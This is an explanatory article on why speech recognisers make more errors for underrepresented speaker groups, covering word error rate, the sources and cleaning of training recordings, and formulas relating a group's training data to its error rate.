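# Training data representativeness and speech recognition errors for underrepresented groups

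## How speech recognisers learn and how their errors are counted

A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, is a computer program that converts recorded speech into written text. Recognisers are used to caption videos, take dictation, transcribe meetings and pass spoken commands to phones. To train one, developers collect recordings of people talking, pair them with written transcripts, and adjust the program until its output comes close to the transcripts. The recordings and transcripts together form the training set. The speakers in it are rarely a fair sample of the people who will use the recogniser, and recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Researchers working on the representativeness of training data study how much of that difference comes from who is in the training set.

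*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), lists four other factors that affect the error rate: the size of the vocabulary, whether the speaker is addressing a machine or another person, the microphone and background noise, and how well the speaker's variety of the language matches the varieties in the training data. For good English-language systems of 2023 and 2024, it gives rough error rates ranging from 1.4% of words on clean audiobook readings to 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The rate is 16.2% on sociolinguistic interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Interviews differ from audiobooks in more than dialect, so these figures alone do not isolate the effect of dialect.

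### Learning from pairs of audio and text

A digital recording is a long list of sound measurements, often 16,000 per second. In most systems, software first divides this list into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window has in 80 or 128 frequency bands. The recogniser is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in these energy values and outputs probabilities for letters or for short fragments of words called tokens.

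During training, the software has the correct text, so it can check how much probability the network gave to each correct token. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3. The software adds up the penalties and shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly to lower the total. It repeats this over the whole training set, often several times.

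For decades developers built recognisers out of separate parts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey, lists four: the extraction of sound features, an acoustic model, a language model, and a search that combines them. The acoustic model links sound to speech units or words. The language model predicts which words are likely to follow one another. For a recording X, the search looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

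P(X | W) × P(W)

where the acoustic model supplies the first factor (how well the sound fits those words) and the language model supplies the second (how likely those words are in the first place). A pronunciation dictionary, which people compiled by hand, connected the speech units to the words. As *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) points out, developers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately.

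In a recogniser with separate acoustic and language models, the acoustic model needs transcribed recordings, while the language model needs only text. A dialect's vowels can therefore be missing from the recordings, or its grammar from the text. Researchers can also test each model on its own, for example by measuring the language model's perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions of a given text get worse.

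### Three current designs

Most newer recognisers are "end-to-end", meaning that developers train one network to turn sound into text, without separate acoustic and language models. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these recognisers into three generations by how much of a language model they contain.

The simplest design is an encoder that outputs characters directly. An encoder is the part of a network that turns audio into a series of numerical descriptions, one for each short stretch of sound. With a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network outputs one character, or a blank, for each stretch. Software then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. The sequence "d i i n _ n e r r", where the underscore is a blank, becomes "dinner". Without the blank, the two n's would merge, giving "diner". Given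 the audio, each output is independent of the others, so this design has no built-in language model, and developers often add one. The transducer, a related method, adds a small network that uses the text produced so far, and it can still transcribe while the speaker is talking.

In an encoder-decoder, a second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, predicting each token from the encoder's description of the audio and the tokens already written. The best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper, whose second version learned from 680,000 hours of speech, 118,000 of them in 96 languages other than English. Because the decoder predicts text from earlier text, it learns a language model from its training transcripts. This helps when the sound is ambiguous, but it also allows the decoder to keep producing plausible sentences with little support from the audio. That is one source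 of hallucination, which is output text that corresponds to nothing in the recording.

The newest design attaches an audio encoder to a pretrained large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict text on very large written collections. The encoder's output enters the LLM where words normally would, and the LLM produces the transcript. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that ordinary transformer decoders and LLM decoders share the same architecture. An LLM decoder, however, has been trained on text alone and could work as a text model without audio. Most of that text is in standard written English, so Ginjala and colleagues asked whether such a decoder would serve speakers of other varieties of English worse.

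All three designs are in use. In March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard of 86 recognisers included 32 open models with ordinary transformer decoders, 26 with CTC, 12 with LLM decoders and 8 with transducers (a few hybrids count twice). Six of the ten most accurate systems on short English recordings had an LLM decoder. CTC models stay popular because they are fast. The most accurate CTC model ranked 34th, with an average of 7.4% of words wrong, but it processed audio at 2,730 times real time. The top-ranked model averaged 5.4% and ran at 525 times real time.

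### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually train speech recognisers in stages because transcribed speech is expensive and untranscribed speech is plentiful. Pre-training is the long first stage, which uses a very large collection of recordings. It often needs no transcripts, because the network learns by predicting what belongs in stretches of audio that software has hidden. Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of recordings, usually with transcripts. Because fine-tuning builds on pre-training, a modest number of hours of speech can change the result a good deal.

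The same pre-trained encoder can work in several designs. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, uses one type of pre-trained encoder for both a CTC recogniser and a recogniser with a transformer decoder. Recent systems add more training stages. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder first trained on about 40 million hours of audio, mostly in Chinese and English, that was pseudo-labelled, meaning transcribed by a machine. The developers then trained the model on a mixture of audio, images and text, and finally fine-tuned it for transcription on a much smaller multilingual set. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process using tens of millions of hours of audio, with a temporary decoder that the developers discarded after using it to train the encoder.

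For such systems, "the training set" is ambiguous. The total hours of audio do not show whether a group's speech is common in the untranscribed audio but almost absent from the transcribed part, or whether the machine transcripts already contain errors that an earlier recogniser made on that group.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript of the same recording and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. There are three kinds of change: a substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. If the human transcript has N words, then

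WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "he is a pastor in this town" and the recogniser outputs "he a pastor in the town".

| Human transcript | he | is | a | pastor | in | this | town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's output | he | – | a | pastor | in | the | town |
| Error | | deletion | | | | substitution | |

That makes one deletion and one substitution in seven words, so WER is 2/7, or 29%. WER weights every word equally, so losing "is" raises it as much as losing "pastor", though losing "pastor" would do more damage to the meaning.

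WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the human transcript and the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says "yes" and the output is "yes I think so", the three insertions against one spoken word give a WER of 300%. A few recordings with long hallucinations can therefore raise a whole group's average. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) found in tests on Dutch that the median WER within a speaker group was mostly below the mean, a sign that some very bad transcripts were raising the mean.

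The score also depends on choices unrelated to the recogniser. Before scoring, most testers normalise both texts by stripping punctuation and capitals, unifying spellings and numbers, and dropping fillers such as "um". The human transcript also involves judgement. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same AAE speech by treating one as the reference and another as the output. The WER between pairs of transcripts ranged from 10% to 20%. This is as large as many of the group differences researchers want to measure, so a comparison between groups is reliable only if the transcribers treated every group's speech the same way.

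### Comparing groups

An overall WER can hide a high error rate in one group. If 90% of the words in a test come from speakers with a WER of 5% and 10% from speakers with a WER of 25%, the overall WER is 7%. Researchers therefore compute WER for each group and usually compare groups by absolute gap or by ratio. The absolute gap is one group's WER minus another's, in percentage points. The WER ratio is the highest group WER divided by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 means all groups have the same WER.

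These two measures can move in opposite directions. Here are invented figures for two recognisers:

| | Group A | Group B | Absolute gap | WER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older recogniser | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2 |
| Newer recogniser | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3 |

The newer recogniser makes fewer errors for both groups, and the gap between them has shrunk by more than half. But Group A used to get twice as many errors as Group B and now gets three times as many, so the disparity has grown when measured as a ratio even though it has narrowed when measured as a difference.

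On recordings of Americans who had all read from the same set of prompts, Ginjala and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3-ASR had the lowest WER for Black speakers of the nine models they tested, at 8.45%. Its WER for White speakers was 2.79%, a ratio of about 3. An older CTC model had a ratio of only 1.58 across ethnic groups, so it would look better by that measure alone, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's WER alongside any relative measure. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that a narrow gap of any kind is no sign of fairness if the recogniser serves everyone badly.

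The size of an error gap also depends on the comparison group, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which speakers were used. Patel and colleagues trained a Dutch recogniser on adult native speech, then trained it again with artificially altered copies of the same recordings. In speech addressed to a machine, WER fell for all five groups they tested: children, native teenagers, non-native teenagers, non-native adults and older adults. The average gap grew from 13.2 to 18.7 points when measured against native teenagers, the group it recognised best, but shrank from 25.5 to 21.5 points when measured against adults from the original Dutch corpus.

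### Two meanings of "representative"

The word "representative" also has more than one meaning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace its use in sampling to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who in the 1890s wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population. On this view, a group that makes up 5% of the population should make up 5% of the sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish this from a sample that covers the population, which includes every relevant kind of member whether or not the proportions match.

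A speech training set can be representative in share or in coverage. Share is the fraction of the set that comes from a group, and in a miniature of the population it matches the group's share of the population. Coverage is the amount of speech from the group, in hours or speakers. A recogniser needs enough of a group's speech to learn from, so merely including the group is not sufficient. A group that makes up 0.5% of a population would have five hours of speech in a proportional set of 1,000 hours, perhaps from a handful of people, while the same 0.5% share of a 680,000-hour set would be 3,400 hours.

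A developer with only 1,000 hours of recordings might deliberately give the group 50 of them. The training set would then reflect the population less accurately but cover the group's speech better. Survey researchers similarly interview extra members of small groups, then weight the answers to restore the true proportions. Weighting works for estimating a national average, but it does much less for a recogniser with five hours of a dialect, because counting those hours ten times adds no new voices, words or pronunciations.

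Coverage is hard to achieve for several attributes at once. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an effort to balance ImageNet, a large collection of pictures, that could balance only one attribute at a time because there were too few examples of each combination of attributes, such as race and gender. Likewise, a speech collection with plenty of women and plenty of AAE speakers may still have very few older women who speak AAE.

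## Where training recordings come from and whom they leave out

To save money, developers mostly train speech recognisers on recordings made for another purpose or by unpaid volunteers. Few speech collections begin with a list of the people a recogniser should serve, so who ends up in the training set depends on the sampling source, meaning the place or procedure that the recordings come from. For example, people without the free time to read a book aloud may be missing from audiobooks, and people who have not been elected may be missing from parliamentary recordings.

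### Volunteers

On the LibriVox website, volunteers publish recordings of themselves reading out-of-copyright books. Researchers built LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English, from those recordings. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 175 audio datasets that appeared in research papers between May 2023 and May 2024. LibriSpeech was the most cited of these, and 35 of the 59 papers on speech referred to LibriVox or a collection derived from it.

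Reading for LibriVox takes a microphone, a quiet room, free time and the confidence to read long texts aloud. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) describes LibriSpeech as American English read speech. A volunteer who speaks AAE and reads a Victorian novel adds AAE vowels but no AAE grammar, because the novelist chose the words. Many of the books are over a century old, so a recogniser that learns a language model from the transcripts learns from old prose. In most of the collections whose transcripts Agnew and colleagues searched, "man" was two to ten times as common as "woman".

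Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, also relies on volunteers, who read short sentences aloud from a screen in more than 100 languages. On its *Common Voice* page, the foundation gives the under-representation of people of colour, gender-diverse people and speakers with marginalised or non-native accents as a reason for the project. But the organisers cannot choose who volunteers, and volunteers have to hear about the project, own a suitable device and read the language fluently. In June 2025 Google researchers found that many of the collection's language subsets had few speakers, according to Slator's *Google Flags Serious Data Quality Issues in Public Multilingual Speech Datasets*.

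Volunteers can also talk freely instead of reading. *Lahjoita puhetta* ("Donate Speech"; Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues, 2022) describes a Finnish campaign that the public broadcaster Yle promoted on radio and television. People talked into a phone or computer about topics such as summer, sport or their pets. The campaign welcomed every variety of Finnish and collected about 3,600 hours from more than 20,000 speakers, covering all regions and age brackets. But women donated over three times as much speech as men, and while the median donor made 8 recordings, one made 1,039. Donors also needed enough Finnish to follow the instructions and the privacy notice, which probably kept out some recent immigrants.

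Moisio and colleagues trained a recogniser on 100 hours of this speech and tested it on the rest of the transcribed recordings. WER was 24.1% for women and 31.8% for men, a gap they attributed to the shortage of male speech. However, phone recordings had a lower WER than computer recordings (24.6% against 27.3%) despite being scarcer, perhaps because phones have better microphones.

### Telephone calls and broadcasts

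Telephone collections contain real conversation, so the speakers choose their own words and grammar. The best known is Switchboard, from the early 1990s, with about 260 hours of calls among 302 men and 241 women across the United States. In CALLHOME, another standard collection, people mostly called family and close friends. Telephone recordings have poorer sound, though, because telephone networks traditionally carry only the lower frequencies of speech. Lin and colleagues also note that the software that compresses calls degrades women's speech more than men's. A collection can therefore include a reasonable share of women but have poorer recordings of them than of men.

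On radio and television, producers and editors choose who speaks. The French broadcasting regulator reported that in 2017 women made up 40% of the people heard on air, but only 29% between six and eight in the evening. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) examines how such an imbalance affects a recogniser. The recordings came from programmes aired between 1998 and 2013, and the recogniser had separate acoustic and language models, so the results describe an earlier generation of systems.

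Garnerin and colleagues' training set held about 100 hours of speech. Women were 33% of the speakers but had 23% of the speaking time. The researchers classed speakers as anchors if they had more than 1% of a show's speaking turns and more than 1% of its speaking time, and as occasional speakers if they had less than 1% of both. Women were 29% of the anchors, and female anchors spoke for 16 minutes on average, compared with 25 minutes for male anchors.

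On another 70 hours of programmes, the recogniser had an average WER of 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. Garnerin and colleagues calculated a WER for each speaker in each episode, and the medians show that the gap was confined to certain kinds of speaker and speech:

| Median WER | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 29% | 25% |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% |
| Occasional speakers | 39% | 29% |
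| Prepared speech | 18% | 21% |
| Spontaneous speech | 61% | 37% |

Garnerin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in recognition errors between women and men, either among anchors or in prepared speech. They suggest that this is because their recogniser adjusted to each voice as it went along. It would have had plenty of speech to adjust to for an anchor, but for an occasional speaker it would have had to rely on its training, in which three quarters of the speech came from men. They proposed checking this by switching the adjustment off, but did not do so.

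The gap has other possible explanations. All the training speech was prepared, and the spontaneous part of the test was only about 14 hours from seven shows, so a few noisy or chaotic programmes with many female guests could have widened the gap. The gap also reversed on some shows, including a local-affairs programme called *La Place du Village*, where women had the lower average WER. Garnerin and colleagues also cite 2005 work by Adda-Decker and Lamel that found lower WER for women in both English and French broadcasts.

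### Parliaments and lectures

Many parliaments publish recordings of their sessions with official transcripts, which makes them a cheap source of training data. The speakers are elected adults used to talking in public. Recorded lectures also favour practised speakers. Reid and Williams (2023) found in *Common Voice and Accent Choice* that the distribution of accents in TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, is unknown because the collection does not label them.

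The largest parliamentary collection in a single language, when it came out, was the one that Virkkunen, Rouhe and colleagues (2022) describe in *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus*. It has 3,087 hours of speech from only 449 people. Other sources spread their hours over speakers very differently:

| Collection | Transcribed hours | Speakers | Average per speaker | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish Parliament | 3,087 | 449 | 6.9 hours | 40% of speakers and of speech |
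| Switchboard | 260 | 543 | 29 minutes | 44% of speakers |
| Donated Finnish speech | 1,601 | 17,821 | 5.4 minutes | over three times as much speech as men |
| French broadcasts | 100 | 2,506 | 2.4 minutes | 33% of speakers, 23% of speech |

A parliament can thus supply thousands of hours and still cover only a few hundred voices.

To look for differences between groups, Virkkunen and colleagues trained a recogniser, again of the older kind, on about 100 hours of the collection and tested it on most of the remaining speech, with no speaker in both parts. The overall WER was 23.3%. It was lower for women than for men, although women supplied only 22% of the training speech. Women had almost exactly the same share in the French broadcasts, where the recogniser did worse on women. A group's share of the training set therefore does not predict its WER on its own, at least for gender. Comparing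 separate collections cannot show how much a group's share matters, because the collections also differ in language, style and equipment.

WER also rose with age and was lower for more educated men. Dialect made no significant difference in a regression that included other traits. Virkkunen and colleagues had no direct record of how each politician spoke, so they estimated dialect from place of birth.

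Formal speech might explain this, since politicians who read from notes may drop much of their home dialect. Birthplace is also a poor guide to the dialect of someone who moved away as a child. The transcripts obscure dialect too, because parliamentary transcribers replace colloquial forms with written ones, so that *me mennään* ("we go") becomes *me menemme*. The software that matched sound to transcript also discarded passages where speech recognition failed, which may have included some of the strongest dialect.

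But formality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dialect also mattered little in the donated speech, which was casual. The speakers reported their own dialects, and the transcribers wrote down exactly what they said. Speakers from the two dialect groups with the most training data had WERs of 26.0% and 25.1%, close to the average of 26.1%, while non-native speakers had a WER of 31.0%. Moisio and colleagues also found that the correlation between a group's hours of training speech and its WER was −0.69 for age groups but only −0.27 for dialects, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Some of the test speakers were also in the training set, so these error rates are lower than they would be for new speakers.

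The style of speech mattered far more than region. On the donated recordings, the best recogniser trained on parliamentary speech had a WER of 57%, against about 24% for a similar one trained on donated speech. The politicians came from every part of Finland, but hardly any of them spoke as they would at home. These results don't show that dialect is harmless in other languages, because Finnish spelling follows pronunciation closely and both collections had speakers from all over the country.

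### Commissioned recordings

A developer with enough money can order the speech it wants. For *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice data, one of whom described receiving specifications that set the percentage of each accent or gender. Such quotas can still miss a group if the client does not list it, or includes it in a category so broad that the supplier can fill the quota with whoever is easiest to recruit.

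Recordings that meet quotas for different groups of speakers are expensive. An open-source developer told Reid and Williams that suppliers wanted tens of thousands of dollars for access to their data. Two older multilingual collections, SpeechDat and Speecon, cost between €30,000 and €75,000, according to Virkkunen and colleagues. The Finnish part of SpeechDat covers 4,000 speakers and that of Speecon covers 550, mostly reading out digits, commands and sentences. Researchers without such budgets often record whoever is nearby. One set of Finnish conversations between students at Aalto University, recorded from 2013 to 2016, has 218 men and 24 women.

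Outsiders can rarely check whose speech is in a commissioned dataset. For *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, Reid and Williams contacted ten commercial suppliers. Three replied, and none of them was comfortable being quoted directly. Agnew and colleagues came across 77 proprietary datasets, 61 of which had not been released by their owners.

### Captioned web audio

OpenAI assembled Whisper's training set from audio on the internet that already had transcripts. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting 680,000 hours as very diverse in speakers, environments and recording equipment. The set is this large because OpenAI accepted transcripts that nobody had checked by hand, so the developers had to filter out the bad ones.

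The filters worked roughly as follows.

- Many transcripts online are the output of other recognisers. The developers looked for signs of this, such as text all in capitals, text all in lower case or a complete absence of commas, and removed those transcripts.
- Software identified the language of the audio and the language of the text. If they differed, the developers left the pair out of the transcription data. Where the text was in English, they used the pair to teach Whisper translation.
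- They removed near-duplicate transcripts.
- They trained an early version of Whisper and calculated its error rate on each source of recordings. Then they inspected sources by hand, starting with those that were large and had high error rates, and deleted the poor ones. Many had incomplete transcripts, or text that did not line up with the sound.

Each of these steps has a good reason, but some could also remove speakers. Deleting machine-made captions removes the speech of people whose videos have no other captions, who are probably less likely to be broadcasters or companies. If the language-detection software misidentified strongly accented English as another language, that recording would have gone into the translation data. Sorting sources by error rate directs inspectors to the speech that the early model handled worst, although a person who listens can at least tell an unfamiliar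 accent from a bad transcript. Radford and colleagues do not report how many hours each filter removed, or whose speech it was.

Very little is known about the speakers who remained. Radford and colleagues break the data down by language, but they don't break the English speech down by accent, age, gender or race. They say most languages have under 1,000 hours because the collection drew mainly on English-centric parts of the internet. Agnew and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not said which sites the recordings came from. Nobody outside the company can check what share of the set comes from any group. One small clue is that early versions of Whisper tended to guess speakers' names, because many training transcripts included them. Transcripts of interviews, panels and broadcasts usually include names, so the set may contain a good deal of professional speech.

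### How cleaning can remove speakers again

To find faulty transcripts, developers often run an existing recogniser over the recordings, compare its output with the human transcripts and discard any clip where the word error rate (WER) is too high. This removes clips with wrong transcripts, but it can also remove clips with correct transcripts because the recogniser transcribed the speech incorrectly.

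Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-LoRA*, used recordings of American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual science tutor. Following earlier work, they transcribed the recordings with a large version of Whisper and dropped every utterance with a WER above 50%, along with very short and very long ones. That left 133 hours for training, 21 for development and 25 for testing. The filter therefore removed training speech that might have improved the recogniser most. It also removed such speech from the test set, so the 13.1% WER that they measured for an unmodified medium-sized Whisper excludes the utterances that the large version got most wrong.

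Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training set has 90 hours of mainstream speech and 10 hours of a dialect, and that a filter removes 5% of the mainstream speech and 30% of the dialect. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 7.6%. The three hours of dialect removed are also the ones least like the speech the existing recogniser could already transcribe.

Cleaning persists because it often lowers error rates. When Virkkunen and colleagues cleaned the older half of the parliamentary recordings, WER on their development set fell from 10.3% to 8.5%. They did not report the change for each group. Initial processing had already removed 22% of the 2,448 hours of parliamentary data recorded from 2015 to 2020 because of silence, missing transcripts and speech that the recogniser could not handle. They do not give separate figures for these three causes.

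Moisio and colleagues used a more cautious method. They also compared transcripts with a recogniser's output, but excluded a recording only if more than 94% of both words and characters were wrong, which removed 392 of roughly 100,000 recordings. They checked the transcripts with unusually high error rates by hand, found about 20 attached to the wrong recording, and had them corrected. They deliberately kept the noisy recordings.

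### What collections record about their speakers

Measuring how well a training set covers a group requires labels for that group, and most collections have few. In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. Eight gave speakers' gender, two gave accent, and only one gave age or nationality. Agnew and colleagues examined nine widely used audio datasets in detail, including some music datasets. None documented race, ethnicity or disability. GigaSpeech, which combines audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, gave neither age nor gender.

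Accent labels are often too coarse to help. Until mid-2022, Common Voice volunteers who chose to give an accent had to pick from a fixed list, which for English had 16 entries, 12 of them whole countries. Volunteers can now describe their accents in their own words. Reid and Williams's *Common Voice and Accent Choice* found 164 different accents in the first results. Most of the new descriptions had very few speakers. Seventeen people called their accent Midwestern and six called theirs Southern, too few to show whether a recogniser trained on the collection has learned either accent.

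## Why speakers missing from the training set are misheard more often

Training adjusts a speech recogniser to lower its average penalty for mistakes over the whole training set. A group with little speech in the set has little effect on that average, so the recogniser can reach a low average penalty and still mishear the group often. How often it does so also depends on how far the group's pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar differ from those of the speakers who dominate the set.

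### Training minimises an average

If a training set has two groups of speakers, the average penalty L is

L = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' shares of the training set, counted in tokens, and L₁ and L₂ are the average penalties on each group's speech. Suppose that 97% of the tokens come from mainstream speakers and 3% from speakers of a dialect. Lowering the dialect's average penalty by 1 would lower L by 0.03. Lowering the mainstream penalty by only 0.031 would do the same.

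These weights don't matter if the network can fit both groups perfectly, but they do when the groups' speech conflicts. Many speakers of AAE and of Southern American English pronounce "pen" like "pin". Suppose that 95% of the words that sound like "pin" in a training set are "pin" and 5% are "pen". Given only the sound of that word, the network would minimize its average penalty by giving "pin" a probability of 0.95 and "pen" 0.05. It would then write "pin" every time. This would cause no errors for speakers who pronounce the two words differently, but speakers who pronounce them the same would get "pin" whenever they said "pen".

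A real recogniser can also use the other words in the sentence, which may point to "pen", and the rest of the recording, which may reveal the speaker's accent. But the network needs examples and adjustable numbers to learn how to combine these clues.

Larger networks have more room to learn varied speech. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper models trained on many languages and tasks with models trained only on English, adjusting for the amount of computation used for English. The models trained on many languages and tasks did worse on English when they were small, but better at the largest sizes. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages, and found that increasing the scale improved results on languages and dialects with little training speech.

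The length of training matters too. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove that under strong imbalance, the best solution for everyone lies very close to one that ignores the minority. Once a network has fitted the majority, only the minority's few examples still change it, and they do so weakly, so the remaining progress is slow. To demonstrate this, they trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then on all the images, about 3% of which were from the minority. The second stage took an average of 469 passes through the images, although it changed the network's parameters by only about 0.6% overall. This count is not comparable with the two or three passes that Whisper's developers made through their data for most of their models, because one pass through that much speech involves far more adjustments than one through a small set of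 pictures.

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly how a simple linear classifier changes during training. Early on, the classifier could improve faster on the smaller group than on the majority if the smaller group's data were more varied. A group's share of the data became the dominant factor only towards the end. Stopping training early can therefore favour a different group than training to the end would. Neither of these two papers tested speech.

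### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training set. For a group g it is

R_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

R_g is the expected penalty on new examples from the group, n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total across all groups. Researchers estimate the other quantities by training models on datasets that vary in size and in the mix of groups.

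- The first term falls as the group's own examples increase. The constant σ_g² is large if the group has a lot that only its own examples can teach, and p sets how fast the term falls.
- The second term falls as the total increases, whichever group the examples come from. It represents what one group gains from another's data.
- The last term, δ_g, is a floor that remains however much data the developer adds. For speech it could include words that nobody can make out.

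Rolf and colleagues assumed this form rather than deriving it, and they expect it to hold only above some minimum number of examples per group. They illustrate it with a prediction problem in which two groups follow the same rule except for a constant offset. Examples from both groups help to estimate the rule, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its offset. In speech, a dialect that consistently shifts one vowel would be similar. The recogniser can learn which words tend to follow one another from any speaker's recordings, but it can learn the vowel shift only from recordings of that dialect.

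τ_g would be zero if a developer trained a separate recogniser for each group, because each recogniser would learn only from its own group's data. If the grouping were unrelated to how people speak, σ_g would be zero, and only the total amount of training data would matter.

Errors in the human transcripts used for scoring can also look like a floor. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, fine-tuned Whisper on about 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and examined the 2,187 test recordings with a WER of 40% or more. Their software flagged the human transcript as noisy or unclear in 38.6% of them. The true proportion is probably lower, because the software also flagged very short transcripts with a high WER, which a single wrong word can cause. If transcribers make more mistakes on one group's speech, that group's measured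 floor will be higher.

Rolf and colleagues also use the formula to derive the training mix that minimises average error across a whole population. If σ_g is the same for every group and p is 1, each group's best share of the training set is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. For groups that make up 10% and 90% of the population, the square roots are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the smaller group should supply 25% of the training set. Even a developer who cared only about the average would therefore over-sample the small group, because when the training set matches the population, adding an example from that group reduces average error more than adding one from the large group. Giving the small group's existing examples extra weight helped in some of their experiments, but less than starting with a better mix.

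Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, none of them speech. In one image dataset, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own examples, with p close to 0.5, so quadrupling those examples would halve the first term. For predicting book ratings from reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the same genre. But the estimates were unstable. When they used each of ten small pilot samples of the book reviews to choose the best mix of genres for 40,000 new reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

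A group's share of the fine-tuning data sometimes makes no difference to how accurate a model is on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on eleven mixes of the same total size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients at every mix, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if fine-tuning had left that source out. Groups that were scarce in the earlier training, or on which the model had started out worst, did not reliably gain more from a larger share. The distance between the pre-trained model's internal representations of the two groups did help to predict the gain.

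If that holds for speech, it would help explain why some under-represented speakers, such as the women in the Finnish parliamentary recordings, are not misheard more often. But Alloula and colleagues' models had already been trained on data from every group before fine-tuning, so the results do not show that a developer can leave a group out of training altogether.

### From hours to word error rate

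For speech, the best-known estimate of how error falls with data compares languages. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on Fleurs, a collection in which people read the same sentences in 102 languages, and plotted the logarithm of each language's WER against the logarithm of its hours in the training set. The squared correlation was 0.83, so hours accounted for most of the variation between languages. WER halved for every 16-fold increase in hours. Since 2 is the fourth root of 16, WER is proportional to

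hours^(−1/4)

This is the first term of Rolf and colleagues' formula with p = 1/4, no help from other groups and no floor.

Suppose that two groups of speakers followed this line, one with 9,600 hours of training speech and the other with 600. The first group has 16 times as much, so the second group's WER is twice as high. If the first group's WER is 10%, the line gives these figures:

| Group | Hours | WER |
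|---|---|---|
| Large group | 9,600 | 10% |
| Small group | 600 | 20% |
| Small group with 600 hours added | 1,200 | 16.8% |
| Large group with 600 hours added | 10,200 | 9.8% |

Adding 600 hours doubles the small group's training data and cuts its WER by about 16%, or 3.2 points. The same 600 hours would lower the large group's WER by less than 0.2 points. But the small group would need another 9,000 hours to match the large group's WER of 10%.

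If the developer instead multiplied both groups' hours by 16, their WERs would fall to 5% and 10%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 5, but the small group's WER would still be twice the other group's. On this line, collecting more speech in the same proportions lowers both WERs without changing the ratio between them.

### Why dialects may not follow the same line

Dialects of one language share most of their words, spelling and sounds, so training on recordings of one dialect also improves recognition of another. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the second term would then account for much of the error. A dialect with a sixteenth of the mainstream dialect's training hours could therefore have a WER much less than twice the mainstream's.

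The trend across languages also reflects differences other than hours of training data. Radford and colleagues found that many of the languages that did much worse than their hours predicted, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training set. They suggest that the gap could come from less transfer from other languages, a tokenizer that splits those scripts poorly, or differences in data quality.

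The benefit of adding speech can shrink as the training set grows. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on subsets of their data. Increasing the total 16-fold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, lowered the average word error rate on English from 30.5% to 10.9%. A further 12.5-fold increase, to the full set, lowered it only to 9.9%. They could not tell whether English was nearing its lowest achievable error rate or the model was too small, or trained too briefly, to use the extra speech.

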